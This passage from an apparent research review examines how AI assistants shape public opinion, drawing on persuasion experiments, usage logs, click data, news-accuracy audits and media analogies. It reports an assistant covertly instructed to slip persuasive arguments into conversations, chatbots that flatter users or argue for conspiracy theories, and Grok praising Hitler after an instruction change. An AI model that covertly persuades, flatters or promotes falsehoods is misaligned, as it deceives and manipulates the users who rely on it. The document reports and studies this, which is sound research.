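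Surprisingly, repetition did not seem to help. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find an opening to raise the argument. The third of participants with the most predicted openings met the argument 1.87 times on average, and the third with the fewest met it 0.78 times, but the first group's opinions moved no further than the second's. Two brief mentions may be too few for repetition to have a visible effect.

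### Limits in both directions

The experimental setup probably made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on abortion or in a close election. Paying participants for ten conversations a week and suggesting economic topics both created opportunities for persuasion that a normal user would not have provided.

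Other features of the experiment may have made the effect smaller than it could be outside the study. People had used the assistant for only four weeks before the experiment, while someone might use ChatGPT or Claude for years and come to rely on it for medical and money questions. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The assistant's makers changed only its instructions, whereas a determined company could train a model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. The study also doesn't show whether the effect lasts, because the researchers had planned a survey for four weeks later but cancelled it when the first result was so small.

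The assistant argued against whatever each person believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents towards each other, whereas a company with an interest in basic income would push everyone the same way. In this study the quiet argument moved opponents 0.057 standard deviations towards the policy and supporters 0.022 away from it, partly because the models worked in arguments for basic income more easily than arguments against it. A campaign for basic income would move opponents by about as much as in this study and leave most supporters where they were.

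Users whose assistant had the hidden instruction were about 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say it was trying to persuade them than users of the ordinary version, and 0.11 less willing to recommend it to a friend. They used it just as much during the study, but they were being paid to use it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

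The 0.034 estimate covers only one way AI assistants can influence beliefs, which is by making an argument the user did not ask for. When our renter asks whether the tax will raise rents, she wants an answer and reads all of it. She is paying attention, as in the open conversation, but the assistant has no instruction to persuade her. Neither number in the study covers this case, which may be by far the most common.

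### Warnings and perceived bias

The persuasive effect of an open conversation depends partly on what people think of the chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short notice before the conversation, warning that AI models can sound confident without being balanced and that someone can instruct them to persuade. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%. Also telling participants which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect. Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the notice seems to have made them wary of this conversation rather than of AI in general.

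Claiming that a chatbot is politically biased has a similar but smaller effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on at least one question, such as whether rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's leading politicians. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds in three exchanges.

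People who read nothing beforehand moved 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, while those who got the message about bias moved 0.86, or 28% less. In the first group, 34% abandoned their view entirely, compared with 22% in the second. Transcripts show that the people who got the message wrote more and argued more than the others, so they hadn't lost interest.

The true reduction may be larger than 28%. Everyone in the study had first expressed at least moderate agreement with the mistaken view, and some would have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If that accounts for 0.2 points of the change in each group, ChatGPT's own effect fell from 1.00 to 0.66, a drop of 34%. Orchinik and Rand also compared answers before and after the conversation, so the same caution applies to their 48%.

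In both studies, people read the warning immediately before the conversation. Small print that users have scrolled past every day for a year would presumably have less effect. Claims of bias might have more, because politicians repeat them. Assistants could then lose influence mainly among supporters of whichever party attacks them, and the two parties' supporters might grow further apart in their beliefs even if every user received the same answers.

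### Choosing a chatbot of one's own side

People could also avoid an assistant they think is biased by picking one that shares their politics. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots that check news headlines. One drew on left-leaning outlets such as the *Guardian* and the other on right-leaning outlets such as Fox News, and the researchers instructed each to answer from that side's point of view. When 293 Americans could choose between them, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

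The choice of chatbot made less difference than one might expect, so the risk of fragmentation may be smaller than it looks. In a separate experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. When either chatbot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and when either correctly rejected a false one, trust fell by 0.78. The chatbot's politics mattered mainly for true headlines that were unwelcome to the reader, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be from the other political side.

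The two chatbots usually gave the same verdict, however, because He and colleagues had told both to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where they could. Each was right about 80% to 91% of the time. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, as much as a correct answer would have raised it. So people followed the verdict whether or not it was right. If rival companies sold assistants that disagreed about the facts, customers would tend to choose the one on their own side, and their beliefs would probably diverge as a result.

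### Switching a medium off

All of these experiments test the effect of adding a message. Forecasters also want to know the effect of having a whole medium, and the closest test is to pay a random group of people to give one up. Researchers have done this several times with social media.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections. The researchers asked how much money each would want to leave Facebook for four weeks, kept the 61% who would accept $102 or less, and paid a random part of that group to do it. Leaving freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone or seeing friends and family. Afterwards, those who left knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, but their political views were less polarized, by 0.16 standard deviations,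 and they were slightly happier.

A much larger study of the 2020 election found smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, and paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a comparison group left for one week. Among about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users, they found no significant effect on polarization or turnout. Leaving Facebook may have reduced both knowledge of general news and belief in false stories, but the overall knowledge score did not clearly change. The 2020 campaign was hard to escape on any medium, which could explain why leaving one platform made so little difference. The 2018 result on polarization may also have been partly due to chance.

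An experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina found the opposite. Asimovic and colleagues (2021) had people leave Facebook during the week in July when the country commemorates the Srebrenica genocide, and when ethnic hostility online might be at its worst. Those who left ended up with a less favourable view of other ethnic groups, mainly in places where nearly everyone belongs to the same group. A likely reason is that people there spent the time with neighbours like themselves, while Facebook had been one of their few contacts with anyone else. As with early television, the effect depended on what people did instead.

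These experiments, too, change the habits of individuals rather than those of a whole town. Someone who leaves Facebook still hears from friends at work what they read on it that morning. The 2018 study also left out people who would not quit for $102, who are probably the heaviest users.

In a version of this experiment for AI assistants, researchers would have to ask people to log out of ChatGPT and also block Google's AI Overviews, which participants would otherwise see at the top of the page when they went back to Google. They could perhaps do this with a browser extension, but they would also have to check that participants weren't reading the Overviews on their phones. Most participants would presumably return to search engines, so the experiment would measure the difference between an assistant's answer and a page of links, which is the difference a forecaster needs to know for many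 questions.

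## Usage logs, surveys and audits: what people do with AI assistants' answers

Velez and colleagues had to steer their participants towards economic topics because too few raised such topics with the assistant on their own. The companies that run AI assistants know what people ask without being steered, but publish only summaries. These summaries are the best evidence on what people use assistants for.

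### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI researchers and the economist David Deming, is the largest published study. It drew on about 1.5 million conversations up to July 2025. An AI model sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher saw what people had written. The model read each message together with up to ten earlier ones. The table gives the three main topics and two smaller ones that people often discuss.

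| Topic | Examples | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | Tutoring (10.2% on its own), how-to advice, health and fitness | 28.3% |
| Writing | Editing the user's own text, translation | 28.1% |
| Seeking information | Facts about people and events, products, recipes | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | Writing and fixing code | 4.2% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | Talking through a quarrel | 1.9% |

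An answer counts as guidance if the assistant fits it to the user's situation. Our renter is seeking information if she asks whether the council passed the property tax, and guidance if she asks whether to sign a two-year lease before the tax takes effect. But the answer to the second question will probably also tell her something about where rents are going, so counting only the information category understates how much assistants tell people about the world.

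OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorts messages by intent, with 49% classed as asking, 40% as doing (having the assistant produce something) and 11% as expressing, which is neither. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gave new figures. Its main evidence for the trend suggested by its title is a comparison between settings rather than dates. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. Guidance, writing and information are also still the leading topics, although images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

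These logs leave out a good deal. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal accounts, not company accounts or the coding tool Codex, so it understates technical work. According to its description of the project (OpenAI, 2026), the company also excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who opted out of having their conversations used for training. Most importantly, a log ends when the conversation does, so it can show what the assistant told the renter about her lease but not whether she believed it or signed.

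### Counting messages and counting people

Personal support seems rare in the logs, at about one message in fifty. Yet one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, which reports a February 2026 survey. The share is twice as high among adults under 30, as the title of Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* indicates.

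Both can be right. About half of US adults use chatbots, so 10% of adults is about 20% of users. Suppose those users send as many messages as anyone else, and a tenth of their messages are about personal troubles. Then the share of all messages is:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

That is close to the figure in the logs. To estimate how many people an assistant might influence on a subject, a forecaster needs the share of people. The share of messages is more useful for estimating how often this happens.

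The results also depend on how a study categorizes messages. Suppose the renter writes that her rent is going up, she can't sleep for worry, and she wants to know her rights. OpenAI's scheme would count this as asking. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, put such messages in their own category. It examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Conversations that combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. Handing tasks over to ChatGPT did not grow, which is another reason to doubt a general move from asking to doing. People who donate their conversations may hold back the most private ones, so the true share of disclosures could be higher.

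Anecdotes, by contrast, overstate how often people use AI assistants for emotional support. In 2025 an article in *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, based largely on posts in online forums. People are more likely to post about an assistant that consoled them than about one that corrected their grammar. Historians of the telephone had the same problem with letters and newspaper stories.

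### Uses the makers did not advertise

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022 and warned in its launch post that the system sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. The post included four sample conversations, in which the assistant helped fix code, declined to explain how to break into a house, explained a theorem by Fermat and drafted a note to a new neighbour. Writing became one of the main uses. Programming, the first example, made up only 4.2% of messages by 2025, partly because many programmers use other tools.

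Health is the clearest case of a use that OpenAI first discouraged. Its usage rules of March 2023 barred people from using its models to tell someone whether they had a particular illness. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 47% of the ChatGPT users it surveyed had asked the chatbot for health and wellness advice by August 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI launched a product called ChatGPT Health. It had gone from discouraging this use to selling it in less than three years, a change that took telephone companies about forty years with chatting by phone.

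OpenAI argues that ChatGPT helps when no doctor is available. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports the company's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. This doesn't show that people mostly turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed. If people asked at an even rate from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day, and clinics opened from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, 60% of conversations would fall outside clinic hours anyway.

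On the social network X, people tag its built-in assistant, Grok, under someone else's post to ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand collected nearly 1.7 million such requests in English, made to Grok and a similar account run by Perplexity from February to September 2025. These requests made up about 8% of all direct exchanges with the two accounts. When people asked both accounts about the same post, the answers agreed only about half the time and directly contradicted each other in roughly one case in seven.

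Grok's replies are public, so everyone reading the thread sees the same words and can object to them, as with a newspaper. A reply to one request can also reach thousands of people who never asked anything, so counting only the people who use AI to check facts would miss most of the audience.

### News and elections

A small but growing share of people get news from AI assistants. Haner reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Only 3% did so often, and 1% preferred chatbots to other sources. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, weekly use of AI for news rose from 7% to 10%, and 1% called AI their main source.

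The two surveys give different results for the United States. Press Gazette notes that news use was not rising there or in Britain in the Reuters Institute's data. The institute published in June and Pew ran its survey in August, so some of the growth may have happened in between. The questions also differ, since one covers the past week and the other covers general habits.

The wording of a survey question can affect the result more than a year of growth in use. In February 2026, 13% of US adults told Pew they used chatbots for news, according to The Next Web. But when Pew let people answer "rarely" as well as "sometimes" and "often", 25% said in August 2025 that they got at least some news from chatbots, and 35% said so in August 2026. Those two results suggest a figure of about 30% for February 2026, more than twice the 13% Pew reported. Many people seem to come across news in a chatbot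 without thinking of that as using the chatbot for news.

Most people who get news from AI assistants also have other sources. The Reuters Institute found weekly use at 18% among those who follow the news most intensively and 7% among those who look at it once a day. People who follow the news intensively can compare an assistant's account with several others. If assistants later spread to people who follow little news, the same answers could have a larger effect, because those people have less to compare them with.

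Even fewer Americans use chatbots for information about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms in October 2026, three weeks before the vote. Most of them wanted to know about candidates or issues. The share was higher in a survey of about 2,500 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the week before the 2024 general election, 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

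Chatbot use grew a great deal between those dates, so the British figure is probably higher because of the kind of election and what the survey question asked. A general election interests more people than midterms do. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a tax will raise rents may well be gathering information relevant to her vote without thinking of it as election information.

### Who checks the answer

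In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so this is more than four in ten of those users. Chatbot users were also more likely than search engine users to say they clicked to verify something. These figures are self-reported, and people may misremember their clicks or want to seem careful.

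Browsing records avoid both problems. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) drew on 900 US adults who let an app record the pages they visited in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on one of its cited sources in 1% of visits. The records cover every kind of search, not only news, so they don't directly contradict the survey. But the gap is wide enough that forecasters shouldn't use people's own reports of checking sources to measure how much they check.

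Pew also compared searches with and without a summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked on an ordinary result about half as often, and more of them stopped browsing. But Google does not add summaries at random. They appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants to visit a website and will click, while someone who asks when a war ended may be satisfied with what the results page shows. People might have clicked less on the question searches even without an AI summary.

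Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, solved this with a browser extension. An experiment on giving up AI would need a similar one. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

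| Study and measure | With AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pew: visits with a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Pew: visits after which browsing ended | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The experiment's figures cover only searches for which Google would have shown a summary. On these, the summary reduced clicks by 38%. On other searches the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension affected only the summaries. In a revised version of the paper, the reduction is 39.8%. Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of clicks.

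The experiment also provides a check on Pew's simpler method. Among people who saw Google as usual, searches with a summary averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63. That is 40% fewer clicks with a summary, close to the 38% from the randomized comparison. So the summaries themselves, rather than the kinds of question that trigger them, probably account for most of the gap that Pew found. Pew's click rates are much lower overall, perhaps because Pew counted only the next page a person visited and matched it against search results collected some weeks later.

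The summaries appeared in about 42% of searches, which makes the effect on all searches smaller:

0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.10 fewer clicks per search

Without summaries the average would have been about 0.62, so the overall drop is about 16%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* claims that as much as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another site. But in the experiment, more than half of the searches that would have shown a summary ended without such a click even when the summary was hidden.

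In about 18 of every 100 searches with a summary, someone who would have opened a web page didn't. These people were no less satisfied with their searches than the group without summaries, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer, so this doesn't show whether they ended up knowing less. The UK AI Security Institute came closer to measuring knowledge in randomized trials with 2,858 people. It found that talking to a chatbot about political issues improved their ability to tell true statements from false ones as much as searching the web did. But those participants had been asked to research a topic. Someone who only glances at a summary above the links, which Pew found had a median length of 67 words, may learn less.

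### Grading the answers

Failing to check an answer does little harm if the answer is right. In May and June 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest test of whether assistants answer news questions correctly. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a shared set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, avoiding the assistant's own opinions, and giving enough context. For each criterion, they recorded no problem, some problem or a significant problem.

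The broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common fault was sourcing, for example when an assistant cited a page that did not support its claim, so the 45% is not a rate of factual errors, though people often quote it as one. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after he had died and Leo XIV had been elected. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for readers, but they published their criteria.

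A smaller BBC test in December 2024 gives a rough trend. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers in that test and in 37% of the BBC's share of the answers in 2025. Some of the questions differed, so easier questions could explain part of the improvement.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI companies, found the opposite trend. It regularly asks ten chatbots about ten false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, but they declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. If refusals are excluded, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, about half the increase found when they are included. The share of all responses that correctly rejected the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, so whether the assistants got better or worse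 depends on how bad one considers a refusal.

Users' impressions don't establish how accurate chatbots' news is. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that in 2025 about half of those who got news this way at least sometimes saw something they thought was inaccurate. A year later the share was 57%, but users may have been encountering more errors or just getting better at noticing them. According to Plainspoke's *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026), a newsletter that summarizes Pew's results, the share who found it easy to tell what was true rose from 24% to 29% over the same year, and the share who found it difficult rose from a third to 36%, so fewer people were unsure.

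Companies have since replaced the models behind all of these assistants, so the percentages describe 2025. A more lasting limit is that auditors choose the questions. They pick recent news and popular falsehoods because those are hard, while most people's questions are easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of questions are about news and assistants get 20% of those wrong, but only 2% of the rest:

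0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029

The overall error rate would be about 3%, a seventh of the rate in the audit. The renter's question about a city tax could still be harder than anything the auditors asked, because assistants may find few sources on one city council's vote.

### Belief offloading

Some researchers worry less about wrong answers than about people who stop working things out for themselves. Belief offloading means taking over a belief from an assistant without forming it oneself. It is a special case of cognitive offloading, which includes harmless habits such as keeping telephone numbers in a phone. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set three conditions:

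1. Dependence: the person holds the belief at least partly because of what the assistant wrote, including how it framed the matter.
2. Action: she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. Persistence: she goes on doing so later and in other settings.

In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an assistant where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an expensive supermarket. She keeps shopping there, although she might otherwise have chosen a cheaper shop, and gradually comes to be seen, and to see herself, as rather posh. The paper first requires all three conditions, but later allows that the first two, dependence and action, may be enough. This matters for measurement, because a researcher could test for those two in an afternoon but would need months to test for the third, persistence.

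None of the evidence on AI assistants so far meets all three conditions. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show dependence and some persistence, but the researchers picked the topics and did not observe what people did afterwards. The browsing data show that many people stop at the summary. They may have accepted it without thought, or they may have already known most of it and wanted only a date.

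A good test would start with questions that people ask for their own reasons. Researchers could randomly assign each person one of two accurate answers, for example one that stresses landlords' costs or one that stresses the supply of housing. They could then compare the two groups' decisions and, some weeks later, ask people about the tax without letting them consult the assistant. People who donate their conversations, as the users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan did, could make this easier if they also agreed to later surveys.

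The researchers would also need a group who had read about the tax in a newspaper. Guingrich and colleagues argue that an assistant differs from a human source because it generates and frames a belief instead of passing on one that somebody holds. But the newspaper readers Lippmann described also took most of their beliefs ready-made, from editors who had chosen what to stress. The researchers could ask both groups for their reasons and what would change their minds. If the newspaper readers gave no fuller answers than the assistant's users, the assistant has changed where people get their beliefs, but not how much of the thinking they do themselves.

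## Arguments from analogy: which earlier medium AI assistants resemble

No study has followed a whole population as it moved to AI assistants, so many forecasts of public belief rely on analogies with older media. People's views of the world should grow more alike if assistants resemble the American television networks of the 1960s, and further apart if they resemble social media. Journalists and researchers argued about this through much of 2026, and both sides drew on media history.

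### The likeness to broadcasting

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into converging and diverging kinds, and his main example of a converging medium is network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the American televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. With only three networks, each did best by aiming at everybody, whereas a channel among dozens can win viewers by being different. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) explains that there were so few networks because programmes were expensive to make and broadcast spectrum was limited.

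Matthews's *Are you there Grok?*, in The Argument, makes a similar case about AI. Only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power to train a leading model. The companies use much of the same training text, hire from the same few thousand researchers, and train their models to agree with mainstream experts. Matthews adds that rival models tend to describe an event the same way. After an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether the video showed her trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that it did not, which annoyed many conservatives on X. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

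The philosopher Dan Williams gave the argument its best-known form in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public and that AI models are "a technocratising force" that moves it back. Williams's explanation is that AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level help, and that partisan or false answers would make the product worse and could expose them to legal action. According to *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, on the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams also likens assistants to the "intelligence bureaus" that Lippmann wanted to gather facts for citizens and officials. But Williams calls the thesis highly speculative and expects only a marginal effect.

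Even if Williams is right, people who agree more are not necessarily better informed. Matthews recalls that in 1961 CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Viewers of all three networks could share a picture of the country that left out a good deal.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

The best-known attempt to measure convergence is John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 *Financial Times* column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. According to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), the column used tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans.

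A critical article in UnHerd (2026) describes the method. Burn-Murdoch set up AI models as simulated users, gave half of them opinions taken from the survey, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If a chatbot's answer sits at +15 on a scale from −100 (far left) to +100 (far right), and each user moves a fifth of the way towards it, a conservative at +80 moves to +67 and a centrist at 0 moves to +3. Burn-Murdoch reports roughly this pattern for Grok, which pushed most people to the right but drew conservative hardliners towards the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pushed most people slightly left and drew far-left users towards the centre. The chatbots also almost never agreed with false claims such as a link between vaccines and autism.

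Much of this result comes from the formula. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the spread of opinion shrinks by exactly a fifth, even if the answer is an extreme one. Let k measure how far the answer follows the user's own opinion, from 0 (the same answer for all) to 1 (a perfect echo). Then:

spread after / spread before = 0.8 + 0.2k

A chatbot whose answers move halfway toward each user's view still shrinks the spread of opinion by a tenth. The formula shows fragmentation only when k is above 1, which means that chatbots give answers more extreme than users' own views. The test is therefore informative because it found that the chatbots' answers were less extreme than hardliners' opinions. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held when the chatbots had information about a user's politics, so UnHerd's complaint that he ignored flattery is too strong, at least for short conversations.

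The size of the effect depends on the 20% weight, and UnHerd's criticism of that weight is more convincing. Burn-Murdoch based it on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which chatbots were instructed to persuade. The quiet assistant tested by Velez and colleagues had only about a tenth of the effect of open persuasion. Reducing the weight to a tenth, from 20% to 2%, would mean that the spread shrinks by 2% at most.

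*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, objects to the survey's left-right scale. After an exchange between the blogger and Burn-Murdoch, it concludes that the questions were picked to separate Democrats from Republicans, and that the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the moderation consists of moving ordinary Democrats towards the right.

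The test also includes no real people. *DeliberationBench* (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans, and 44% of those who discussed US political issues with an AI model said it had changed their views. But people can change their views without moving closer together, so this figure doesn't settle the dispute either.

### Which way the answers lean

A medium can make people more alike while moving them all in one direction. Most larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). The Argument attributes this to the training text, in which newspapers and academic publishers have a far larger share than they do on the internet. It also reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper put 15 questions to three models in several languages, and the answers tended to be liberal and secular even in languages whose typical speakers are neither. Assistants could therefore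 bring countries' opinions closer together while moving opinion a long way in some of them.

Analyses disagree about Grok's political position. Burn-Murdoch places it on the centre-right, while one analysis cited by The Argument put Grok 4 slightly to the left of Claude. The *New York Times* found that Grok had moved right on government and the economy but still leaned left on social questions. All three could be correct, because the analyses used different questions and perhaps different versions of Grok. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) argues that an assistant has no fixed ideological position and that its political behavior varies with the user, the topic and the release. Some assistants also decline questions that others answer. A forecaster who uses one number for an assistant's leaning should at least say which version and topics it describes.

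A small slant can grow if people use assistants to write to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a social network in which an AI system rewords what people post, and finds that the direction of its bias affects where group opinion settles. A simple version shows why. Say each person's opinion is 20% their original view and 80% the average of what they read, and the assistant shifts every message one point to the left. Opinion stops moving when the average shift, s, satisfies:

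s = 0.8 × (s + 1), so s = 4

A one-point slant has grown to four points because people repeat opinions that the assistant has already shifted, and the assistant then shifts them again. The spread of opinion is the same as it would have been without the assistant, so a survey that measured only convergence or fragmentation would not detect any effect.

### Flattery, personalization and control

People who expect fragmentation point out that an assistant can give everyone a different answer. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes efforts to place a "bespoke AI" between each user and the internet. This AI would learn the user's tastes and values and repackage information to match. Current assistants already show signs of this. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (2026) reports that a model can begin to mirror the user's opinions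 over long conversations. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a finding that flattering chatbots endorse users' views almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust these chatbots more.

The social scientists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect advertising to make AI assistants flatter users more. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The company says the adverts do not influence answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company that sells attention will still gradually design its product to keep people talking, and that people rarely return to an assistant that contradicts them.

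But the three television networks also depended on advertising, and it led them to make programmes for everybody. Each network could send only one programme at a time to all its viewers, so offending half the audience would cost it money. Facebook could show each person something different. Advertising therefore seems to fragment an audience only where the company can personalize what it shows, and the dispute depends on how much assistants will do so. Matthews thinks that most people ask short questions without much background, and that severe flattery affects a minority after very long conversations, though he admits he is unsure. His argument weakens if companies make memory of past conversations standard.

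People can also fragment the answers by asking for different things. Our renter might ask for the best case against the property tax while a tenants' organizer asks the same assistant for the best case in favour. Each would come away with better arguments for what they already believed. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research on AI search in which people still saw a one-sided selection even when the model was designed to be neutral. The Argument replies that a few companies still control production, whatever users ask for. That is a good point about the companies' power, but people's beliefs depend on the answers they read.

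Questions of fact seem different, because even the left- and right-leaning chatbots that He and colleagues built usually agreed about a headline. On present evidence, assistants seem more likely to bring people to agree on facts, such as whether the council passed the tax, than on judgments, such as whether it should have.

Flattery does not always divide people. Wang and colleagues point out that an assistant's tendency to agree can reinforce a view among like-minded people, but can also soften a reply to an opponent by accommodating some of what the opponent wrote. They expect reinforcement to be common on social media, where people mostly talk to their own side.

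Both sides cite Grok on whether owners can control a model's politics. In 2025 its maker, xAI, told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company had to undo many of the changes. The Argument takes this as evidence that a model's politics are hard to change without ruining the product. The episode also shows that an owner can, within days, change what millions of people read, and a subtler attempt might succeed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case *for* the conspiracy. Instructing the model to use only accurate information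 greatly reduced the harm, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. The likeness to broadcasting is therefore less comforting, because a medium that brings people together is also valuable to control.

### Shared errors

Convergence has a cost even when the owner is honest. Imagine a city with ten equally popular newspapers, each wrong on a tenth of questions, independently of the others. On average 10% of readers have the wrong answer, but the chance that at least six papers are wrong together, and so mislead a majority, is tiny:

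P(6 or more of 10 wrong) ≈ 0.00015, or about one question in 7,000

Suppose instead that everyone uses the same assistant, and it is wrong on only 5% of questions. On average, half as many people are misinformed as with the newspapers, but everyone is misinformed on the same questions. The difference is smaller in practice, because real newspapers copy from each other and from the same agencies. A city that decides by majority vote might still do better with the newspapers, because a majority would be less likely to be misinformed on the same question.

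The errors would probably be most common on unusual subjects, such as a single city's tax. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* explains that training a statistical model for good average performance means accepting worse results in rare cases, and that the model may give no sign that a case is rare.

In *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, Ghafouri (2025) suggests that people would accept this because accepting a fluent answer takes much less effort than comparing sources. They therefore defer to the model, which pulls ideas towards the statistical average. Ghafouri also sees a possible benefit, since standardized knowledge could be easier to combine across fields if users question it and contribute their own ideas. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for political beliefs.

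The supply of new material could shrink too. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled a society in which people who get private answers from AI stop working things out in public, which leaves less shared knowledge for people and the AI. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reply that some of that reasoning may still be happening in private. They add that shared knowledge collapses in the model only if people cut their effort sharply, and nobody has measured whether they do.

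A third position, presented in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), is that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will go on following little political news and public opinion is hard to change for long. The small effects in the trial by Velez and colleagues fit this view.

### What printing did

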